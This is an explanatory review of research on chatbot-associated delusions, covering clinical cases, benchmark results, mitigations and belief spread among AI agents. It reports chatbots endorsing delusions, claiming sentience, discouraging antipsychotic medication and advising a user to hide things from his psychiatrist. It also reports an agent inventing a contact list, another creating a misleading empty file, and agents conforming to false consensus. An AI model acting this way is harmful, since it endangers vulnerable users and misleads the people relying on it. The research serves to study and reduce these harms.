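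A user's dependence on a chatbot differs from a child's dependence on a deluded parent because the user can disagree without fear of rejection. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that this safety is part of the attraction, especially for people with social anxiety. One patient later wrote that he had come to depend on the chatbot's feedback and had started ignoring his family, friends and doctors.

The sharpest difference is that a chatbot usually learns about the user's surroundings only from the user. A deluded woman's sister can look out of the window and see that no car is there. In the Ann and Ben example, outside evidence pulled each party a fraction *d* of the way back to uncertainty every round. If the fractions differ, confidence keeps growing when the product of the two influences exceeds the product of the two fractions. If one party receives no outside evidence, the second product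 is zero, and any mutual influence is enough to keep confidence growing. A chatbot's training pulls it somewhat toward ordinary views, so its fraction is not zero, but it may be small in a long conversation.

### Who is the inducer?

The first published case of this kind from a psychiatric clinic shows how hard it is to tell whether the user or the chatbot introduced the delusion. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. After she gave it more details and encouraged it to use "magical realism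 energy", it listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

She introduced the idea, so by Lasègue and Falret's definition she was the inducer and the chatbot was the credulous partner. Its replies reassured her and helped develop the delusion, as Bleuler thought an induced person does for the inducer. But the chatbot also had an air of authority, which in the classic account belongs to the inducer.

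Nielsen and Osler take the comparison to mean that the chatbot is the inducer, and object that this attributes psychosis to a machine. They add that Lasègue and Falret distinguished an insane inducer from a merely absurd partner, whereas the chatbot is not insane and the user may be more than absurd. This is a good argument against treating the chatbot as an insane inducer. But Dohnány and colleagues describe influence in both directions and don't give either party a fixed role.

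The effect of separating the user from the chatbot should depend on which of them is the inducer. In the classic account, the induced person recovers once the inducer is gone, and the inducer stays ill. If the user had the idea first, taking away the chatbot should leave much of the delusion in place, though perhaps in a less elaborate form. Separation should reduce the delusion more if the idea came from the chatbot, as with the person in the chat logs whose belief that they could see the future began with the chatbot's mistaken physics.

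The chatbot may also have little effect in either role. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it, so an encouraging reply is not necessarily worse than a sceptical one for someone who is already convinced. In the Human Line Project survey, the clinicians found that only 50 of the 102 reports with delusions clearly described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The true share could be much higher, since many accounts were brief.

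### What happened when people stopped using the chatbot

Four published cases give some idea of what separation does. In each, doctors were treating the patient at the same time.

| Patient | Chatbot use | Other treatment and changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26, first episode | Apparently stopped in hospital | Antipsychotics, a sedative for sleep, stimulant withheld | Delusions resolved within a week |
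| The same woman, three months later | Resumed after discharge | Antipsychotic stopped, stimulant restarted, little sleep | Delusions returned, then resolved on an antipsychotic |
| Man in his 30s | Banned on the ward, limited afterwards | Antipsychotic (later stopped), sleeping tablets, therapy, no recreational drugs | Recovered over some weeks |
| Girl, 13 | Parents confiscated her phone | Antipsychotic and a short course of sedatives | Mania resolved in three weeks, depression followed |
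| Man, 19 | Reduced | Antipsychotic injections, weekly education sessions, peer group | Conviction weakened over about three months |

The woman's relapse after she returned to ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it first seems, because her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant she took for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Both episodes also followed a loss of sleep, the second during air travel. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. They think this supports the view that its role was coincidental, although her chat logs persuaded them that it had helped form the delusions the first time.

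*Substance-induced manic psychosis*, a case report by Shah and Morrin, gives the clearest account of a ban on chatbot use. The patient had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. GPT-4o affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine. He refused the drug in the emergency department, partly because of this advice. On the ward he accepted it, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". His sleep and insight improved over two weeks.

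He then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit. His chatbot use had remained restricted, but doctors there found him mildly manic on arrival, so the restriction had not been enough to keep him well. He refused olanzapine again and recovered without it, so olanzapine explains less of his recovery. Rest, therapy and the time since his drug use could all have helped. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he took before the episode its most likely cause.

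*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a probable viral infection, total insomnia and a family history of mood disorder, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The depression suggests an underlying illness that the chatbot may have worsened or brought on sooner, but probably did not cause.

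*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose doctors explicitly borrowed from the treatment of shared delusions. He already believed that online media contained coded messages for him when he began spending his evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. The team talked with him about the harm Noah's advice had done rather than arguing over whether it was right. They also helped him delete the chat history and turn off memory, and moved him to monthly injections so that he no longer had to decide about tablets every day. He later said he was disappointed in Noah for misleading him. His stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, so he may have improved mainly because he was finally getting the medication.

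In two of the four cases, the chatbot could have prolonged the illness by discouraging treatment, regardless of its effect on the delusion itself. None of the cases shows the effect of separation alone. The survey can't show it either, because most of its 185 reports gave no outcome. Only eight mentioned recovery, and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms.

Some people have pulled away without anyone taking the chatbot from them. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a man who began to pull away on the night he was stranded and sleeping rough in Oregon. Others keep using chatbots after a spiral ends. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster on the interviews by Yang and colleagues, quotes one person who was too productive with chatbots to stop using them.

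A user can delete the conversation that supports a false belief and go on using the same chatbot for email, an option that doesn't exist with a deluded relative. Separation from a chatbot can therefore mean losing the device, clearing the context and memory, or switching to another model, and these may have different effects. For example, a doctor who takes away a user's phone also cuts off messages from friends, who might have helped.

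### Can a chatbot share a delusion that it does not hold?

The most basic objection to the comparison is that a chatbot has no convictions. Dohnány and colleagues accept this and speak of a chatbot's "beliefs" only as part of a role it plays. A dissatisfied user can also issue new instructions or start again, as they note, but two people who share a delusion can't erase their history together.

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, reply that the two parties don't need to share a conviction if their roles fit together. The user supplies the belief and the emotional investment, and the chatbot supplies confirmation and continuity. This seems right but incomplete. A reply that endorses a delusion reads the same whether or not anyone believes it, but conviction also keeps a human partner consistent from one day to the next. A chatbot can persist in a position throughout a long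 conversation because its earlier replies shape its later ones, but it may lose this consistency when it no longer has that context.

Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that a chatbot's disagreement can't have the force of a person's. A wife who disagrees strains the marriage, but a chatbot has no relationship at stake, so its refusals feel like procedure. They think users are caught in a *double bind*, a situation in which every response breaks one of two conflicting demands. Leaving feels like abandoning someone, but to stay they must ignore that nobody is there. Some users escape by deciding that the chatbot is conscious but silenced. In one illustrative exchange, the chatbot says that it follows guidelines, and the user concludes that it is "restricted".

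This could explain why disclaimers often fail, but the argument is philosophical and there is little evidence for it. Allan Brooks's case is a counterexample to its strongest form. He gave up his theory soon after Gemini told him it was almost certainly false, even though Gemini had no more at stake than ChatGPT did. It may have helped that he had no long relationship with Gemini.

### Is "psychosis" the right word?

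Nielsen and Osler argue that "AI psychosis" groups people by what their beliefs are about. Psychiatrists normally try to identify the underlying disorder, because the same belief, such as that the neighbours are spying, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each may need different treatment. The label can also cover people who are not ill. Falling in love with a chatbot is a fairly predictable response to a product designed to encourage attachment, and someone who does may otherwise see the world much as their friends do. If such people fear being called psychotic, they may be less willing to talk about their attachment.

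The survey supports part of this objection. Even among people who reported harm, clinicians found clear delusions in only 55 per cent of the accounts, and pairs of raters agreed only moderately on which accounts contained them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also mentions users whose "spiritual awakening" experiences are profound and destabilising but not recognised as mental illness. Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The term doesn't claim that AI is the cause, but it still applies only to people who are psychotic.

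Changing the name would not settle whether user and chatbot reinforce each other's statements, since a loop could strengthen an overvalued idea as easily as a delusion. But the objection counts against *folie à deux* as a general description, because that term also implies a delusion. Nielsen and Osler themselves see one reason to keep the more alarming label, since it pressures companies to make their products safer.

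They also propose that describing the problem in terms of beliefs misses *existential drift*, a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. Other people normally keep this sense stable because they see the world from a different viewpoint and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no viewpoint of its own but responds as if it did, so a user can feel part of a shared world while moving into a private one. Some users would notice a growing distance from everyone else, but the chatbot's companionship would hide it from others.

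On this account, refuting one claim would not be enough, because someone might accept that their theory of numbers is wrong and still find ordinary life unreal, or soon adopt another grand idea. Nielsen and Osler call the proposal speculative, and nobody has measured existential drift in chatbot users. Such drift also overlaps with the effects that isolation and growing conviction would have on their own. Researchers could test the proposal by following people who have given up a false belief, to see whether they still feel estranged and whether that feeling predicts relapse.

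### One model, many users

A deluded relative usually influences one or two people, but hundreds of millions use the same chatbot, and a single update can change its behaviour for all of them. Shared delusions among chatbot users could therefore plausibly be compared to an outbreak instead. The chatbot could spread false beliefs to many users directly, as a contaminated well spreads disease, or users could pass them to one another.

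The dates in the survey are consistent with a common source. Eighty-six reports included a start date for the harm, and most of these fell between April and September 2025, a period that began with the overly flattering GPT-4o update and the arrival of ChatGPT's memory across chats. But chatbot use was also growing, and the timing of the survey could have produced much of the peak. It ran from August 2025 to early February 2026, so people who fell ill in December had little time to recognise the problem and report it, compared with those whose troubles had started that spring or summer.

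For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners said their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbots' messages had very similar themes, including spirals, recursion, consciousness and alchemical symbols. Many users described themselves and the chatbot as a "dyad", and some eventually posted little except text the chatbot had written. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, mostly involving GPT-4o. She suspects an update of 27 March, because the surge came before the memory feature of 10 April and the sycophantic update later that month.

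The shared themes are good evidence that these cases are connected, just as the unusual movements in tic videos helped show a connection between patients who had never met, but they don't show how the cases are connected. GPT-4o may have produced the same imagery for many people independently, in which case the model would be the common source. But users also passed the imagery on by posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on a later model, GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. Users also published "spores", files that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. This can't happen in folie à deux, because the inducer is a person and can't be copied.

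Lopez compares the personas to parasites, which spread without intending to, and the later post *Persona Parasitology* examines what that comparison would predict. A simpler explanation for the spread is that people share text that moves them, or believe they are helping a conscious being. Posts alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right or how firmly anyone believed what they posted. Lopez also reports that heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis, people with mental illness and people interested in mysticism seemed most susceptible. There was no comparison group, so this pattern may only reflect who posts in such forums.

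Unlike people affected by mass psychogenic illness, members of these communities share ideas rather than bodily symptoms, seek one another out, and may stay involved for months. Lopez considers psychosis the exception among them and many cases fairly harmless. The communities have more in common with a new religious movement. Nielsen and Osler contrast chatbot users with members of cults and conspiracy groups, who at least belong to a real community, but the people who exchange seeds on Reddit also belong to one.

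The outbreak comparison probably fits only some users. Among the 102 survey reports with delusions, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, but only 17 had mystical themes about technology. Many of the rest were about persecution, scientific discovery or religion. The published results don't show that these users had met one another or seen the same posts. For someone like Brooks, who developed a theory alone with ChatGPT, two people who share a delusion are still the better comparison.

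Meeting other users can also help people leave a spiral. CBS News reports that two support groups, one for users and one for their friends and relatives, have more than 300 members around the world. The man stranded in Oregon joined the Human Line Project's online group after he began to pull away. There he could compare experiences with people who no longer believed what their chatbots had told them.

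## Do current chatbots still support delusions, and what reduces it?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it so sycophantic that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the model partly by scoring its replies on accuracy, safety and whether users like them, among other things. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, so this probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It flattered people,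 validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback that had helped make the model too agreeable. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before OpenAI withdrew the update that the company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

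OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test results are good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its core training.

The withdrawn update can't account for most of the reported harm, since it was in general use for only a few days. Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi in May, after the update was withdrawn. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024 and found that it already accepted delusional claims. When a user with no earlier conversation described a malevolent being in his mirror, the model recommended a paranormal investigator.

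### Replaying real conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models do better. It uses 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them. For each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. The researchers score this reply but don't add it to the conversation, so every model answers the same messages after the same history. Another model, GPT-5.1, checks the replies for 16 behaviours. In earlier tests, its judgements matched the majority view of human readers about 80 per cent of the time.

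Moore and colleagues class four of the behaviours as "delusional": endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming false abilities and using mystical themes. These appeared in 86.2 per cent of the original replies, 50.3 per cent of GPT-4o's replies when the researchers ran it again, and 15.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies. The table shows some of the individual behaviours, each measured on passages chosen for that behaviour.

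| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm | Discourages violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% | 20.6% |
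| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright. Most of its 15.6 per cent comes from mystical themes, which appeared in 41.1 per cent of its replies in the passages chosen for them. These themes are milder than endorsement, but not always harmless. GPT-5.4 told a user who had promised to make it feel things, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset."

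The figure for the original replies is inflated because the researchers chose passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly. Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in half of its replies, at random. About one in 18 passages with ten replies will contain eight or more endorsements, and the average in those passages will be 82 per cent. If researchers pick only those passages and run the same, unchanged chatbot on them again, it will score about 50 per cent. The actual gap between 86.2 and 50.3 per cent may have other causes too. The researchers ran a November 2024 version of GPT-4o without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory, and some of the original replies came from other models.

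The fairer comparison is therefore between GPT-5.4 and the GPT-4o that the researchers ran themselves. It shows a large improvement of 34.7 percentage points (confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6). But neither figure estimates how often these models support delusions in ordinary use, since most conversations are nothing like those in the study.

Newer and larger models are not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which showed delusional behaviour in 32.3 per cent of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user, or claimed a special bond, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0 against 13.6 per cent). Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before replying made no reliable difference. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed delusions but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a model that rarely agrees with delusions may still do little to protect the user.

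### Longer histories

In the self-harm passages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of replies. With another 350 messages of the same conversation before the passage, the rate rose to 41.1 per cent. Both rates probably overstate how often it failed the user, because not every reply needs to repeat the warning, but the increase is still worrying. Some of the increase may come from a difference in the sample, because the higher figure includes only conversations long enough to have those 350 earlier messages.

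In a separate analysis, the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and expressions of attachment by about six, and made the model about four points less likely to discourage harm. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

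### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can't learn from a replayed log how the conversation would have gone after a better reply, so several groups have instead written the user's messages themselves or had a language model write them. Their results depend heavily on how the study is designed.

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, introduced Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion grows over 12 turns and ends in a plan that could do harm. They scored eight models on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). The average score was 0.91, and models suggested outside help in only 37 per cent of the turns where it was appropriate. Models did worse when the delusion and the intended harm were hidden in ordinary-sounding requests. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average score, at 0.26.

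Claude Sonnet 4 was among the worst models in another test. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models one message a day for 30 days from a stressed, isolated and sleepless man who slowly becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated whether each model recognised that he might be ill. By their ratings, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. The most likely reason for the contrast is that this man's decline is slower and more ambiguous than anything in Psychosis-bench. A model that refuses a plainly dangerous plan may still miss signs of illness in the weeks before it.

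Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech, uses a language model to play an impressionable user in 30 conversations of 20 turns. The Decoder reports that in the benchmark's first results, from 2025, GPT-5 scored over 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 only 22.4. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) repeated 14 of these scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using human graders. They tested each model on the ChatGPT website, which ordinary people use, and through the API, which programmers and nearly all automated tests use. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

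Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with results from August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. A test result can evidently go out of date within two months without any public sign that the model has changed.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations, pairing each delusional conversation with one in which the user was equally distressed but not deluded. Fewer than 5 per cent of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion, compared with 41 to 61 per cent for the other four models, which anyone can download and run. One of these four, OLMo-3-7B, suggested help in 37.2 per cent of replies when a user without delusions mentioned self-harm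 or harming others, but in only 8.3 per cent when the user was also deluded. When asked, the models recognised the distress about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to act on it when the user was deluded.

Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions more often in the replayed logs (11.9 per cent) than in these simulations. This is expected because the real histories were already full of replies that endorsed the delusion, whereas the simulations started with none.

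| Test | Source of the user's messages | Length | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Fixed scripts | 12 turns | How users react to a reply |
| Sterna and colleagues | One fixed script | 30 messages | How users react, and other kinds of delusion |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A language model | 20 turns | Real people, memory and long conversations |
| Aquilina and colleagues | A language model | 16 turns | Real people, and delusions of persecution |
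| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher playing one man | Up to 116 turns | Other stories, and variation between replies |
| Moore and colleagues | Real users | 20 messages, more in a separate test | How users react, and people who came to no harm |

The best models in these tests rarely endorse a delusion outright, but others still do so often. The newest model tested is GPT-5.5, so the results don't show how models released later in 2026 behave.

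### Training against sycophancy

The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 shows that a company can greatly reduce its chatbots' support for delusions. Outsiders can't tell which change was responsible, because OpenAI altered many things between the two models and they can't test each one separately.

Removing flattery is probably not enough to stop chatbots from supporting delusions. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the user's delusion, and found little or no praise in several of the most dangerous replies. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website, but GPT-5 Instant produced the chatbot's half of the delusional conversation with Lee, the fictional user who believed he lived in a simulation. GPT-5.2 usually resisted the delusion when the researchers gave it this conversation in December 2025, three months after recording it.

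It seems more important that the model doesn't take a false premise for granted. In the delusional conversations that Aquilina and colleagues studied, models that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In the matching conversations without delusions, they were slightly more likely to (+0.26). In one reply, Gemini 3 Pro urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, which was good advice, but on the grounds that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. If Lee decided that the tablets hid the glitches, the reply would give him no reason to take them.

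### Disagreeing without driving the user away

Psychiatrists are usually careful about contradicting a delusion. According to Aquilina and colleagues' summary of clinical guidance, a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship, while agreement strengthens the belief. Clinicians therefore acknowledge the fear or distress, ask how the belief affects the person's life, and question it cautiously. A chatbot that challenges a delusion bluntly may lose the user even faster than a doctor would, because the user can easily switch to another chatbot.

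None of these tests measures whether blunt replies drive users away, because the user in a fixed script sends the next message however cold the last reply was. A model can therefore score well by being blunt. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the man in Sterna and colleagues' script as a possible psychiatric case on day 3, when he had reported only mild oddities, and on 28 of the 30 days it advised him to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. A real user might have left on day 3 and looked for something more sympathetic.

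Models don't seem to need bluntness to be safe. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported delusions at similarly low rates, but Haiku's replies were more dismissive of the user's feelings, scoring 0.71 against GPT-5.5's 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Directness doesn't always backfire, though, as Brooks's exchange with Gemini showed.

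Disagreeing is even harder after a chatbot has spent weeks agreeing. Nicholls and colleagues think that a sudden reversal could feel like betrayal and leave the user alone with beliefs the chatbot had helped to build. They favour the approach Claude Opus 4.5 took in most of its replies, where it stopped the conversation, admitted that the earlier messages had been wrong, explained the change and urged Lee to contact someone. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the earlier claims as metaphors instead. A user who had taken them literally might find this evasive. Claude was not reliable either, and in one reply after the full 116 turns it told Lee that his awakening was real while warning him not to recruit followers. These judgements are based on reading the replies, and nobody has tested which kind of correction a deluded person is most likely to accept.

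### Resetting the context and limiting memory

Starting a new conversation removes the replies that supported the delusion. This should help with GPT-4o, whose replies to Lee became much riskier as the history grew. But a reset also removes the evidence that the user is unwell. On a safety scale from 0 to 3, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.96 with no history, 2.79 after 50 turns and 2.47 after 116. GPT-5.2 rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns. With no history, GPT-5.2 offered Lee perceptual tests for checking reality. After 50 turns, it refused to help with such experiments and told him his interpretations were becoming fixed.

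This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.4 did worse with more history. Perhaps some history helps a good model recognise the problem, but hundreds of further messages make its responses worse. GPT-5.4 already had up to 20 messages of warning signs before the researchers added more, and Claude's score had begun to fall by turn 116. But this is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and conversations.

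In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, having the model summarise the conversation before each reply reduced the odds that it would suggest help by 39 per cent. It also seemed to make support for the delusion more common, though that increase could be due to chance. The summaries, which shorten the history but keep the main facts, may have restated the delusion as background. A summary that recorded the user's sleeplessness and isolation, and marked the unusual claims as unverified, might do better, but Aquilina and colleagues did not test one.

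There is less evidence about memory between conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but says it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Moore and colleagues' replays didn't use memory, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. Limiting memory is a reasonable precaution for someone who is already unwell, but its benefit hasn't been measured.

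### Detecting a delusion and acting on it

A chatbot could also monitor a conversation for signs of delusion and change its replies when they appear. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that adjusting replies to a running score of the user's delusional language substantially slowed the growth of that language. This is encouraging, but people can keep a belief after they stop writing about it.

Aquilina and colleagues tested several versions of this with the four downloadable models. When a model assessed the user's distress before replying, the odds of a more harmful reply fell by 64 per cent in conversations without delusions but by only about 3 per cent in conversations with them. Support for delusions fell clearly only when the model first assessed whether the user was deluded and then wrote itself guidance on how to respond.

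The assessment is the weak point. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of messages from people who were distressed but not deluded. A public chatbot that made the second mistake would treat many grieving or anxious people as psychotic. A separate, more accurate model could do the checking, but it would still need to recognise gradual cases like the one that four of Sterna and colleagues' models never detected.

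A chatbot that recognizes a crisis also has to act on it. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the man in that script as someone in a mental health crisis, but it offered itself as a source of support and never advised him to take a break from using it. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure to protect him, though a supportive chatbot might keep some people talking long enough to accept help.

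### Bringing in other people

Referring users to outside help matters because other people can check what the chatbot can't. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the user's condition worsened, which is preferable. In Sterna and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only once, on day 3.

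Some replies steer users away from professional help. After the full conversation with Lee, Gemini 3 Pro advised him not to tell his psychiatrist about his "awakening". GPT-5.2 was more helpful when he asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. It declined to write that letter and instead drafted one telling them that he was frightened and could no longer cope alone.

Counting referrals doesn't show whether people follow them, and a chatbot usually can't find out. One simulated user told GPT-5 that they had called a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, and then that they were in hospital, while continuing to type, and GPT-5 responded positively throughout. A real user could make up the same story to stop the chatbot's questions. A better measure would be whether users speak to a friend or doctor in the following days, which requires asking them, with their consent.

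Aquilina and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask patients, where relevant, whether a chatbot has responded to their unusual beliefs and what it said. No trial has tested whether asking improves recovery, but it takes little time, and many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody about it. The answer can also change treatment, as it did for the 19-year-old whose chatbot, Noah, had encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic.

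## How do false beliefs arise and spread among AI agents?

AI agents in a group mostly read one another's output, so the group may include nobody who checks claims, whereas a chatbot user may have a friend or doctor who can.

### Messages, shared memory and retrieved documents

Agents most often pass on an error by sending it in a message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Each agent influenced only those after it, so an error could spread without any feedback loop.

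Agents that share memory or files can also pick up a claim without hearing it from the agent that made it. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, while four agents there were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list, instead of replying that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching for it.

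Agents can also spread false beliefs over months through documents that they write and later retrieve. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of newly published web text is written by AI or with its help. An agent that finds three pages in agreement may treat them as independent sources, even if all three repeat one earlier agent's mistake.

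### Two routes to false consensus

Agents can reach a *false consensus*, agreement on a wrong answer, without influencing one another. Developers often have several agents answer the same question and take a vote, assuming that they will seldom all be wrong together. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.8 per cent of questions, and a majority will be wrong on 10.4 per cent. If they run on the same model and always make the same errors, both figures are 20 per cent, and the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

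Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which could mislead unrelated models or people in the same way.

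Agents can also reach a false consensus by conforming, when some abandon a correct answer because the others appear to disagree. Each agent that switches makes the majority look larger to the rest. Reid and colleagues trace this conformity to the same training that makes chatbots agree with users. They cite evidence that a range of leading models conform substantially, and that an agent's confidence in its first answer is strongly related to whether it later conforms.

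A developer can tell whether a shared mistake comes from a common source or from conformity by recording each agent's answer before it sees the others'. If the agents already share the mistake, it comes from a common source. If they adopt it only after the discussion starts, they are conforming. Both can happen in one group, for instance when three copies of a model share an error and a fourth agent adopts it after seeing their answers.

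### Two copies of one model

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model before release, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no task and only open prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in the average conversation. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Anthropic said it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

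The bliss partly depended on the copies having to keep talking. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. In automated safety tests, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns, even though the model had a specific job or role.

One proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which two copies of a model each return a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. But a partner may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that single GPT, Claude and Gemini models claimed subjective experience when prompted to attend continuously to their own processing. Much of the effect may therefore come from text already in the context, as it seems to come from a chatbot's own earlier messages in delusional spirals.

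For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. The bliss ending appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations most often ended in single emoji, and Mythos Preview's most often ended in circular discussion of their inability to stop.

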